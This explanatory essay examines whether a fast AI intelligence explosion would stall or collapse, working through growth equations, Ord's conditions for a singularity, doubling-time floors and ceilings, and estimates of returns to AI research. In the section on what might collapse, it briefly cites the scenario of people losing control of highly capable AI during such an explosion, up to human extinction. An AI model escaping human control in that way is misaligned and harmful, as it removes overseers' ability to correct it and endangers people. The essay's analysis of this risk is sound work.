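# Would a fast intelligence explosion be brief and end in collapse? How its likely duration compares with biological evolution

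## What the claim says, and how a stall differs from a collapse

An intelligence explosion is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) capability rises rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves AI, and each better system does that research better. Researchers call it a software intelligence explosion when the gains come entirely from better algorithms and data while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. One worry is that a fast explosion might be brief and end in collapse, whereas biological evolution, which is far slower, has gone on for billions of years. This worry combines several claims, some much better supported than others, and "collapse" can mean more than one kind of ending.

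### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Vernor Vinge quotes in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

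The Oxford researcher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the argument relies on repetition, with the first machine building a second, the second building a third, and so on. Good's reasoning leaves open how much each machine improves on the last, how long one round takes (Ord calls this the generation time) and where the series ends. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, its successor adds 50 points, and each later machine adds half as much as the one before it. The scores run 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, rising forever without reaching 200.

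AI already takes part in AI research, although people still direct it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating research at the AI company Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. Nearly doubling the pace of improvement is still well short of an intelligence explosion as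 Chan and colleagues define it, in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less.

Researchers disagree about whether a fast intelligence explosion will happen. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, observes that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if AI's acceleration of AI research compounds. Ord told Rob Wiblin (2026) in a July interview that self-improvement probably will not cause an explosion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, ran an economic model of AI research many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, and a software intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. The claim about a burst and a collapse concerns what would happen if a fast explosion did begin.

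### Four shapes of growth

Four curves recur in arguments about how such a period would end. The table gives a short made-up series for each, starting from a capability of 1 in arbitrary units.

| Shape | Rule | Level at steps 0 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Add 100% at every step | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 |
| Super-exponential | Add 100%, then 200%, then 300%, and so on | 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, 720, 5,040, 40,320, 362,880 |
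| S-curve | Add 100%, less a deduction that grows as the level nears 32 | 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 20, 28, 31, 32 |
| Overshoot and decline | Double while supplies last, then drop to what the regular supply supports | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 10, 10, 10 |

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes as long as the one before. In super-exponential growth the percentage rate itself keeps rising and the doublings come faster and faster. Economists often cover both cases with one equation:

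rate of improvement = k × (capability)^p

Here k is a constant and p is the growth exponent. Growth is exponential when p equals 1 and super-exponential when p is above 1. Good's phrase suggests super-exponential growth, but his argument doesn't fix the value of p.

The S-curve in the table follows the logistic equation, which is exponential growth minus a damping term. The damping term cancels a share of the growth equal to the current level divided by the ceiling. With a ceiling of 32, it removes about 3% of the growth at level 1, half at level 16 and all of it at level 32. Ord applies the same damping to super-exponential growth, and that curve also flattens out under a ceiling.

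Overshoot means growth past the level that the continuing supply of resources can support. In the table's last row, suppose each unit of capability burns one unit of fuel per step. At each step, 10 units of fresh fuel arrive and spoil if unused, and a one-off reserve holds 28 more. Growth up to level 8 needs only the fresh fuel. Level 16 takes 6 units from the reserve, and level 32 takes the remaining 22. At the next step the reserve is empty, and only 10 units of capability can keep running.

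The exponential row and the overshoot row are identical for the first six entries. An observer who had only the growth record up to step 5 could not tell them apart without measuring the fuel reserve. The S-curve diverges sooner, but at step 3 it is only one unit behind, which is less than the error in any real measurement of AI capability. Ord reaches a related conclusion about explosive growth: without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, no one can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited stretch. Even steep benchmark trends are therefore weak evidence about how the growth will end.

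### Three things that might collapse

Someone who predicts that an intelligence explosion will "collapse" may mean the rate of progress, the level of capability, or the society that runs the machines. One of these can decline while another grows.

If the growth exponent p is one half, capability grows as the square of time: 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36. The percentage growth rate falls steeply, from 300% to 125%, 78%, 56% and 44%, but each step adds more than the one before it, and capability ends at 36 times its starting level.

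Tadepalli's model has the same property. Its outcome depends on the returns to research, r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. (Tadepalli also tracks a second return, for the range of research tasks that AI can do, and the lower of the two decides the result.) When r is above 1, each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one, so growth accelerates. When r is below 1, the speedup is too small to offset that difficulty, and the growth rate falls, though efficiency keeps rising more slowly than an exponential. Improvements get harder to find because researchers can find each idea only once. Tadepalli's examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up include deleting duplicated text from training data and better balancing a model's size against the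 amount of data. These gains can't be discovered again, but every later model can use them.

In a stall, growth slows or stops, but the level already reached stays. The growth rate can fall without the level ever falling. In a collapse, the level falls a long way because upkeep fails or something destroys what was there.

AI capability depends on knowledge and physical equipment, which would fail in different ways. The knowledge includes algorithms, training methods and trained models, which are files that anyone holding them can copy. The equipment includes chips, power supply and cooling, and needs constant repair and replacement. An electricity shortage would shut machines down and reduce the capability in use until the power came back, but it would not erase the algorithms. The knowledge would be lost only if both the records and the people or machines able to use them disappeared.

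Society is the third candidate, and it need not share the fate of the other two. Chan and colleagues warn that people could lose control of highly capable AI systems during an intelligence explosion, which at the extreme could lead to human extinction. In that scenario, human society might collapse while AI capability was still rising, without anything having run out. For now, AI capability depends more on society than society does on it, because chip factories and power grids need people. A general breakdown of society would therefore lower the level of AI capability too, unless machines had already taken over their own upkeep.

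### The claim as an argument

The claim can be stated as five premises. They refer to a "driver", meaning whatever input or feedback keeps growth going, such as undiscovered improvements, chips, energy, data or money.

1. Fast growth depends on a driver.
2. The driver is finite, and faster growth uses it up sooner.
3. When the driver is gone, growth stops.
4. What people and machines built during the growth then costs more to maintain than the remaining supplies can cover, and it falls apart.
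5. Biological evolution has lasted because it is slow.

No single author seems to have defended all five premises together, and the premises come from separate fields. Growth theory, the branch of economics that models how technology and output build on themselves, deals with premises 1 and 3. Premise 2 concerns how much of each driver is left, which AI forecasters try to estimate. Support for premise 4 comes mainly from ecologists, who study populations that outgrow their food, and from astrobiologists, some of whom have asked whether technological civilisations exhaust themselves. The comparison in premise 5 draws on evolutionary biology. Applying a result from one of these fields to another requires further argument. For instance, a finding about animals that eat through their food supply may not apply to algorithms, which remain available however many people use them.

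Even people who take an intelligence explosion very seriously accept much of the first three premises. Chan and colleagues accept that the returns to research must eventually drop below 1, because AI progress will run into computational and physical limits, but they add that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Ord lists several possible limits to growth: those of intelligence itself, intelligence per unit of resources, silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. He thinks an explosion might level off well below the highest of these. The open questions are when the acceleration ends and what the world looks like afterwards.

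Premise 2 needs a qualification. Faster growth exhausts a fixed stock sooner, and undiscovered improvements may be such a stock. But a power station's output limits how much can run at once, and using it this year doesn't reduce what is available next year. Premise 3 is too strong, because growth with returns below 1 slows but need not stop.

But suppose premises 1 to 3 all hold exactly, and the undiscovered improvements are worth ten doublings of capability. At one doubling a year, growth lasts ten years, and at one doubling a month, it lasts ten months. In both cases, capability ends at 1,024 times its starting level and stays there. The premises therefore support "brief", but they give no reason to expect capability to fall. Ord makes the related point that a model of explosive growth might fit for only a short time and still cover a very large range of capabilities.

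A fall needs some cause beyond those that make growth level off. In Ord's general form, capability, A, changes at the rate f(A) − g(A), where f is the growth that the feedback produces and g is whatever holds it back. At first g is close to zero, and A climbs towards the level where f and g are equal, which Ord calls A*. A smooth curve that obeys this equation cannot pass A* from below, because its speed shrinks to zero as it approaches, so it cannot overshoot A* and then fall back. The phases of an explosion that Ord sketches therefore end in a plateau, and he models no decline.

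A decline requires the sustainable level itself to drop. A reserve may run out, as in the fuel example, or something may destroy part of what growth depends on. Growth in large jumps could also carry the level past A* before the damping takes effect. All of these possibilities fall under premise 4, which adds facts about upkeep that are not in the first three premises.

Whether growth stalls or collapses depends largely on whether the exhausted driver was needed only for growth or also for maintenance. Undiscovered improvements matter only for growth, because a company that has run out of new ideas can still operate its existing systems. Electricity is needed for both. Money is a mixed case, because investors pay for expansion while customers may or may not pay enough to cover the running costs. Anyone who argues for a collapse has to name a driver that is also needed for maintenance and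 show that growth would outrun its regular supply.

Premise 5 is an explanation of a different process, evolution, and premises 1 to 4 could all be true even if it were false. It is meant to suggest a general rule, that fast processes burn out and slow ones last. The comparison supports that rule only if evolution has lasted because it is slow. But evolution may have lasted because sunlight supplies most living things with fresh energy every day, and a supply of that kind could sustain a fast process too.

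## How long self-accelerating growth can last

The growth curves follow the equation rate of improvement = k × (capability)^p. When the growth exponent p is above 1, the exact solution reaches infinity at a definite date, so this kind of growth cannot continue forever. How long a real explosion would last depends on what happens before that date, especially how quickly one AI system can produce the next.

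### Solving the power-law model

Write A for capability, A₀ for its level at the start and t for time. The model is

dA/dt = k × A^p

where dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. Dividing both sides by A^p and adding up the changes from the start to time t gives, for any p other than 1,

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1 − p) × k × t

If p is below 1, the right-hand side and capability both keep rising forever. If p equals 1, capability grows exponentially, following A = A₀ × e^(kt), which also has no end date.

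If p is above 1, then 1 − p is negative, and the right-hand side falls by the same amount each year until it reaches zero. The left-hand side is now 1 divided by a power of A, which approaches zero only as A goes to infinity. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the date:

t* = 1 / [(p − 1) × k × A₀^(p−1)]

Kendiukhov (2020) derives the same formula in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*. The term k × A₀^(p−1) is the initial growth rate, so the date depends only on that rate and how far p is above 1. Every case in the table starts with a capability of 1 and a growth rate of 100% a year, compounded continuously.

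| p | Capability after t years | Time to reach 1,024 | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)^2 | 62 years | never |
| 1 | e^t | 6.9 years | never |
| 1.1 | (10/(10 − t))^10 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 | (2/(2 − t))^2 | 1.9 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | just under 1 year | 1 year |

When p is above 1, growth in this model is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date, because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. At p = 2 the fraction is one half, so the first doubling takes six months and all the later ones fit into the next six. At p = 1.1 the fraction is about 93%, so the first ten doublings take five years, the next ten take two and a half, and the ten after that take fifteen months. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that lowering the exponent towards 1 delays the singularity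 but does not eliminate it until p reaches 1.

The value of p has an economic interpretation, which Ord sets out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, technology A improves at the rate

δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ their individual productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above zero, because new ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research, L equals the stock of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the AI software, which is A itself. Holding computing power fixed and substituting for L gives a growth exponent of p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore super-exponential when λ is larger than β, which is the same threshold as returns to research of 1.

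In this version of the model, A measures how efficiently AI labour runs, and the explosion is in the amount of labour. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making each system more intelligent.

Modellers typically expect the equation to stop matching reality before t*, so they do not expect capability to become infinite. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes otherwise. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote that infinities in science usually indicate "a breakdown of the validity of the equations". Kendiukhov treats t* as a change of regime, comparable to a phase transition in physics. Capability might then level off, grow more slowly or decline. The equation has no term for upkeep or dwindling supplies, so an infinity in the model is not evidence that a collapse would follow.

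Super-exponential growth need not reach infinity at a finite date if it follows a rule other than a power law. For a general rule dA/dt = f(A), each small gain in capability takes a time proportional to 1/f(A), so the total time to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ upwards. Growth is singular if this integral is finite. The integral is infinite for f(A) = A × log(A), which grows faster than the exponential rule's f(A) = A but more slowly than any power of A above 1. Capability then grows as an exponential of an exponential, so the number of doublings grows exponentially, but capability stays finite at every date. Moravec also found this case. Ord suggests that it could arise if each researcher's output rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, though he concedes that a little duplication or depletion of ideas would disrupt this growth pattern.

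### Improvement in rounds

Ord mainly objects that the standard model treats improvement as continuous. AI systems improve in rounds, because an improvement speeds up research only after someone has built it into a system that does research. Ord compares this with the howl from a microphone placed too close to a loudspeaker. If the two were 30 metres apart, sound would take about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume would rise in steps about a tenth of a second apart.

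Let Aₙ be capability after n rounds. The stepwise version of the model is

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Suppose f(A) = A², which corresponds to p = 2. Capability starts at 1 and grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the next five rounds. The continuous equation with the same rule reaches infinity after one round's worth of time, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. The stepwise version stays finite at every round, however steep the rule, because each round adds only a finite amount.

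So a singularity requires infinitely many rounds within a finite period. The generation time, Tₙ, is the length of round n. If every round takes six months, only 20 fit into ten years. The rounds have to get shorter, and whether a singularity occurs depends on how quickly they do.

If round n takes 12/n months, the rounds last 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on. They shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so only finitely many finish by any given date. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before (12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on), infinitely many rounds fit within 24 months. The total is finite even if round lengths shrink only slightly faster than 12/n, for example as 12/n^1.01.

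Ord combines these facts in what he calls the Singularity Theorem. Write ΔAₙ for the capability that round n adds. Then

A(t) has a singularity if and only if ΣTₙ converges and ΣΔAₙ diverges to +∞

The requirement on Tₙ, called the Zeno condition, is that the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite period. It is named after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. The requirement on ΔAₙ, called the boundlessness condition, is that the gains add up to more than any finite level. The proof has three cases. If the Zeno condition fails, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, so capability is still finite. If the boundlessness condition fails, capability stays under a ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If both conditions hold, capability passes every finite level before the total time runs out.

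Easily meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Ord imagines a system whose capability A is multiplied by 2^A in every round, while the generation time falls as 1/n. This growth is extremely fast, but it isn't singular because it doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. A system that adds only 1/n to its capability in round n does so if its generation time falls as 1/n^1.01. A curve's steepness is its rise divided by its run, and in a process made of finite steps, it can become infinite in a finite time only if the run shrinks towards zero.

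A falling doubling time is therefore not enough to produce a singularity. If every round of research takes six months and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16, the doubling time falls from 6 months to 3 and then to 1.5. It could keep falling towards zero without a singularity, because each round would still take six months. A report that AI capability is doubling faster doesn't show whether research rounds are getting shorter or each round is producing a larger gain.

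### When rounds can't get any shorter

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The feedback loops in AI development differ greatly in length. Developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing method takes decades, and designing a better way to train a large model takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that organises how a model works through a task, in seconds, but this leaves the model unchanged, and the gains would probably run out soon. AI researchers could shorten the slower loops, but each seems likely to include some step with a minimum duration.

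The minimum time needed to acquire some abilities may be long. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) summarises an interview in which Ord argues that running a large company or being a partner in a law firm takes experience that may need calendar time, particularly where it comes from events that happen once a decade. Copies of a system can pool what they have seen, but none can experience an event that hasn't happened yet. This argument concerns practical competence in the wider economy, so it has less force against fast progress in programming or mathematics.

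If every round takes at least some minimum time, T_min, a system can complete at most t/T_min rounds in time t, so the Zeno condition fails and a singularity is impossible. Growth then approaches linear if each round adds the same amount, or exponential if each round adds the same percentage. With 50% gains and one-month rounds, for example, capability doubles about every 1.7 months.

Ord finds it quite plausible that each round delivers the same percentage gain, and he bases his account of how an explosion would unfold on this assumption. He doesn't derive it from evidence about AI research. A floor on generation time rules out a singularity whatever the gains are, but it produces steady exponential growth only if the percentage gain per round stays constant. Growth would remain super-exponential if the gains increased each round, and would become slower than exponential if they shrank because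 ideas became harder to find.

On Ord's assumption, an explosion has four phases, which he numbers from 0.

In phase 0, growth is exponential at the pace of human research. In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls towards machine speed. The percentage growth rate rises, which makes growth super-exponential, but the rise slows as the generation time nears its floor. In phase 2, growth is exponential again, at the much faster pace of fully automated research. In phase 3, growth slows as capability approaches its ceiling, and capability levels off.

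Acceleration ends when the rounds stop getting shorter, but growth continues until capability nears its ceiling. Most of the growth in capability could still lie ahead when phase 1 ends, although someone watching might conclude that the explosion was over because the rate of progress had stopped rising.

### Solomonoff's doublings, with a floor and a ceiling

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff built one of the earliest mathematical models of an intelligence explosion. In his 1985 essay, computing power per dollar doubles every four years while only human computer scientists do the research. Once AI systems double the number of researchers, the doubling time falls to two years. The added computing power then runs more artificial researchers, who shorten the next doubling time.

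In Solomonoff's equations, growth becomes infinite after a period that depends on annual spending. He measured spending as a share of the cost, at the starting price, of matching the whole human computer science community with artificial researchers. Growth becomes infinite after 4.62 years if the full amount is spent every year, 11.11 years if a tenth is spent, and 21.51 years if a hundredth is spent. Cutting the budget by 99% therefore makes the process last less than five times as long. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, and he forecast growth of at least a hundredfold for the 11-year case.

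Moravec (1999), *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reaches a similar result from a different assumption, that each fixed addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, the model becomes the power law with p = 2. Moravec called his assumption about knowledge "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often replace old ones instead of adding to them. But speed still became infinite in finite time under several much weaker versions of the assumption.

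Ord reduces Solomonoff's model to a simple series. The first doubling of computing speed takes 24 months. It also doubles the speed of the digital researchers, so the second doubling takes 12 months, the third 6, the fourth 3, and so on:

24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 48 months

Each doubling is one round, and the rounds satisfy the Zeno condition. But meeting the condition quickly becomes physically unreasonable. On this schedule, the twentieth doubling would take about two minutes, and a new generation of chips would have to be designed, manufactured and installed in that time.

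Now suppose that no doubling can take less than one month, and that capability can double only 20 times before it reaches its ceiling, at about a million times the starting level. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 months. The sixth would have taken three weeks without the one-month minimum, but it and the 14 after it now take a month each. Capability therefore reaches the ceiling after 46.5 + 15 = 61.5 months.

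The next table gives the total time in months for other floors and ceilings. The first doubling takes 24 months in every case.

| Shortest possible doubling | Ceiling of 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) | Ceiling of 20 doublings (about 1 million times) | Ceiling of 40 doublings (about 1 trillion times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 1 month | 51.5 | 61.5 | 81.5 |
| 3 months | 63 | 93 | 153 |
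| 6 months | 84 | 144 | 264 |

If doubling times have no floor, the ceiling on the number of doublings hardly affects the duration, because the last doublings take almost no time. With a floor, the time spent at top speed is roughly the number of doublings left multiplied by the shortest possible doubling time, so a higher ceiling or a longer floor makes the explosion last longer. With a ceiling of 40 doublings and a floor of six months, growth continues for 22 years. A faster start shortens the explosion. If the first doubling took 12 months instead of 24, the case with a one-month floor and 20 doublings would end after 38.5 months.

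These totals assume that growth continues at full speed until capability reaches the ceiling. If growth slows gradually instead, as in the logistic equation, capability in the 61.5-month case would take about six and a half months longer to come within 1% of the ceiling. Capability does not fall afterwards in any of the cases.

Faster rounds therefore mean a shorter explosion only for a given ceiling. An explosion with faster rounds can last longer if its ceiling is more distant. In the table, an explosion with one-month rounds and 40 doublings lasts 81.5 months, while one with three-month rounds and 10 doublings lasts 63 months.

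Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gets an even wider range of durations from a different model. In this model, an improvement in AI affects later research only after a fixed delay, which Burtsev sets at half a year. A number R compares the boost that an improvement gives to later research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effects of small improvements grow when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. Extra research effort can speed up this growth, but only to a maximum rate of ln(R) divided by the delay. With R = 2, the effect can double no faster than once every six months, however much money and computing power go into the research.

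Burtsev then simulates the time between two illustrative thresholds, one for artificial general intelligence (broad competence across many kinds of work) and a higher one for superintelligence. Without feedback from AI to AI research, the interval is 72 years. It falls to 53, 12, 2.7 and 0.45 years as the feedback gets stronger. These intervals are demonstrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured the strength of the feedback and Burtsev chose its values to show different kinds of behaviour.

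The shortest interval, 0.45 years, is less than one feedback cycle. Earlier improvements had already raised research productivity so much that the system crossed from one threshold to the other before its latest gains had fed back into research. A minimum generation time limits the number of rounds per year but not the progress made in each one, which weakens any argument that slow training cycles would keep an explosion gradual.

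The amplification in Burtsev's model ends because research gets harder as capability nears the limit of the current approach, but the capability already gained remains. A new kind of AI design could raise the limit and start another burst, so a period of rapid progress might consist of several bursts with slower growth between them.

### What growth records and test scores can show

No finite set of measurements can settle whether growth will be singular. Both conditions of the Singularity Theorem concern infinite sums, and any finite number of rounds adds only a finite amount to them. Slow growth may later speed up, and fast growth may slow down. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continues, capability after t months is about e^(0.05t²), which is more than a thousandfold increase in the first year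 but finite at every date. Under the power-law model, by contrast, growth with a rising rate always reaches infinity in finite time.

Ord accepts measured returns above 1 over some range as evidence for an explosion, and returns below 1 as evidence against one. But near the borderline, the outcome depends on tiny differences in the returns or in how much the rounds shorten, and existing measurements of intelligence are much too rough to detect them.

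Past growth does not show how much time is left either. In the floor-and-ceiling example with a one-month floor, the first 46.5 months are identical for all three ceilings, but the time remaining after that is 5, 15 or 35 months, depending on the ceiling. Ord proposes that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training of a model and for the reinforcement learning that follows. These reports would show whether generations were still getting shorter, but not how high the ceiling is.

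Whether progress appears steady or accelerating also depends on how capability is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating scale. But Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, which determines the odds of winning. Measured by those odds, the same programs have improved exponentially.

Whether growth is singular does not depend on the choice between a scale and its logarithm. If a quantity rises past every limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord shows that the test for a singularity gives the same result on any two measures if each grows without bound whenever the other does. The date on which growth reaches a plateau is also the same on both scales. The choice of scale therefore affects claims about when an explosion ends less than claims about how explosive it was.

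The answer does change when one measure is unbounded and the other is not. A system that succeeds on 99% of tasks fails once in 100 attempts on average, and one that succeeds on 99.9% fails once in 1,000. At 100%, the average number of attempts between failures is infinite, but the success rate is only at its maximum. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, behaves somewhat like the number of attempts between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task METR tests, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

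## Whether AI research would run out of improvements to find

The first driver that a fast intelligence explosion might exhaust is the supply of undiscovered improvements to AI software, such as better training methods, more efficient model designs and cleaner data. How long a software intelligence explosion lasts depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how quickly AI adds to the research effort.

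### Returns to research

Ideas get harder to find because researchers take the easy ones first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has required ever more research effort. Researchers also duplicate each other's work. If λ, the exponent for duplication in Jones's model, is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only 52%.

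More efficient software counteracts this, because the same chips can then run more AI researchers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare the two effects with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time, the doublings get so short that infinitely many fit into eight months.

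The returns to research, r, measure this balance. Efficiency doubles r times each time cumulative research doubles, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Each doubling also provides twice as many researchers, so if they don't duplicate each other's work, the time per doubling is multiplied by 2^(1/r) / 2.

| r | Research for the next doubling, relative to the last | Time for the next doubling, relative to the last | Growth exponent p | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
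|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 0 | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 1.17 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 1.5 | 3.3 years |

In Jones's model, r equals λ/β, so the growth exponent p is 1 + β × (r − 1), which is above 1 exactly when r is. For a given r, duplicated effort doesn't change whether p is above 1, but it makes any acceleration or slowdown more gradual. With λ at 0.6, each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last when r = 2, and 1.52 times as long when r = 0.5.

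Software can still improve very quickly for a year if returns (r) are below 1. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in under a year, even though each doubling takes longer than the last.

### Estimates from past progress

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. For image recognition from 2012 to 2022, Epoch found that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time research effort doubled, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

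These figures leave out much of what makes newer AI systems useful, such as new capabilities and techniques that developers apply after the main training. Allowing for both, Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 1 to 4. They then lowered this to 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly, and it would not grow that way in a software-only explosion.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden made the adjustments one at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

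| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Start from Epoch's figure for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Count the extra capability that efficient training buys | 2.8 |
| Add gains from techniques applied after the main training | 4 |
| Stop the growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Remove easy gains that come from working at a new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy gains that researchers will have used up by 2030 | 1.2 |

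The final figure is close enough to the threshold that changing a single step can move it across. Without the doubling for capability, it would be about 0.6. That doubling is a judgement between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden allow for the uncertainty by letting r range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they report a chance of about 60% that it is above 1. But this result follows almost directly from the range they chose, because they spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of r, which puts 58% of it above 1.

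Tadepalli reaches a similar figure from different data. The returns are 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for the range of research tasks that AI can do, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Both have to be above 1, because people would remain a bottleneck on any tasks AI couldn't do, and a fixed stock of chips couldn't run enough AI if it were inefficient. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations.

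The largest unknown in that model is how fast efficiency has been improving, and existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced a software intelligence explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Tadepalli's near-even overall odds therefore come largely from poor measurement, and better data could raise or lower them substantially.

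### How the explosion fizzles out in Forethought's forecast

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They hold computing power constant. They assume this 900-fold increase in thinking speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, because experiments and duplicated effort limit the benefit. They base that range partly on a survey of five AI researchers and a simple economic formula.

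Davidson and Houlden also estimate how far software could improve before reaching a ceiling, the best software that a fixed amount of computing power could support. They assume that training the first fully automated researchers takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up, so software could improve by about 4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before it learned as efficiently as a person. Allowing for uncertainty, they widen this to between 2 and 6. They then estimate how far human learning falls short of the best possible. For example, people live too briefly to learn from much data, and little of what they study concerns AI. Multiplying the possible gains from fixing seven such shortcomings suggests another 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, which they cut to 4 to 10 in case they had counted some gains twice. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

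With these inputs, they estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Getting from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT took about three years. Because they attribute half of recent progress to growing computing power, three years of overall progress is equivalent to six years of progress from software alone. The forecast applies only if AI has fully automated AI research and nobody slows that research down to check for safety.

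The explosion ends in the model because r falls by a fixed amount each time software doubles, reaching zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 after a sixth of the doublings to the ceiling, and progress slows from then on.

Suppose the ceiling is 40 doublings away and every other input has its median value. Software starts to double every 11 days, compared with every three months recently, by Davidson and Houlden's estimate. After seven doublings, the doubling time reaches its minimum of about 10 days. The first 20 doublings take less than eight months and the next ten take about 20 months, but the 36th takes about 22 years. Almost all the acceleration comes from the initial eightfold jump, because the feedback between AI and AI research adds only another 15% at its peak. If r were 2.4 instead, progress would keep accelerating until software had covered more than half the distance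 to the ceiling. In both cases progress eventually stalls, but nothing in the model could make software lose the gains it has made.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) expect a much smaller explosion. According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Barnett doubt that it would continue after algorithmic progress had made software ten times as efficient. That gain is just over three doublings, which would take about five weeks at the pace in the example above.

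Past progress shows that gains larger than tenfold are possible. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But computing power and the number of researchers also grew throughout those years, so this record can't show how much software could improve on a fixed stock of chips.

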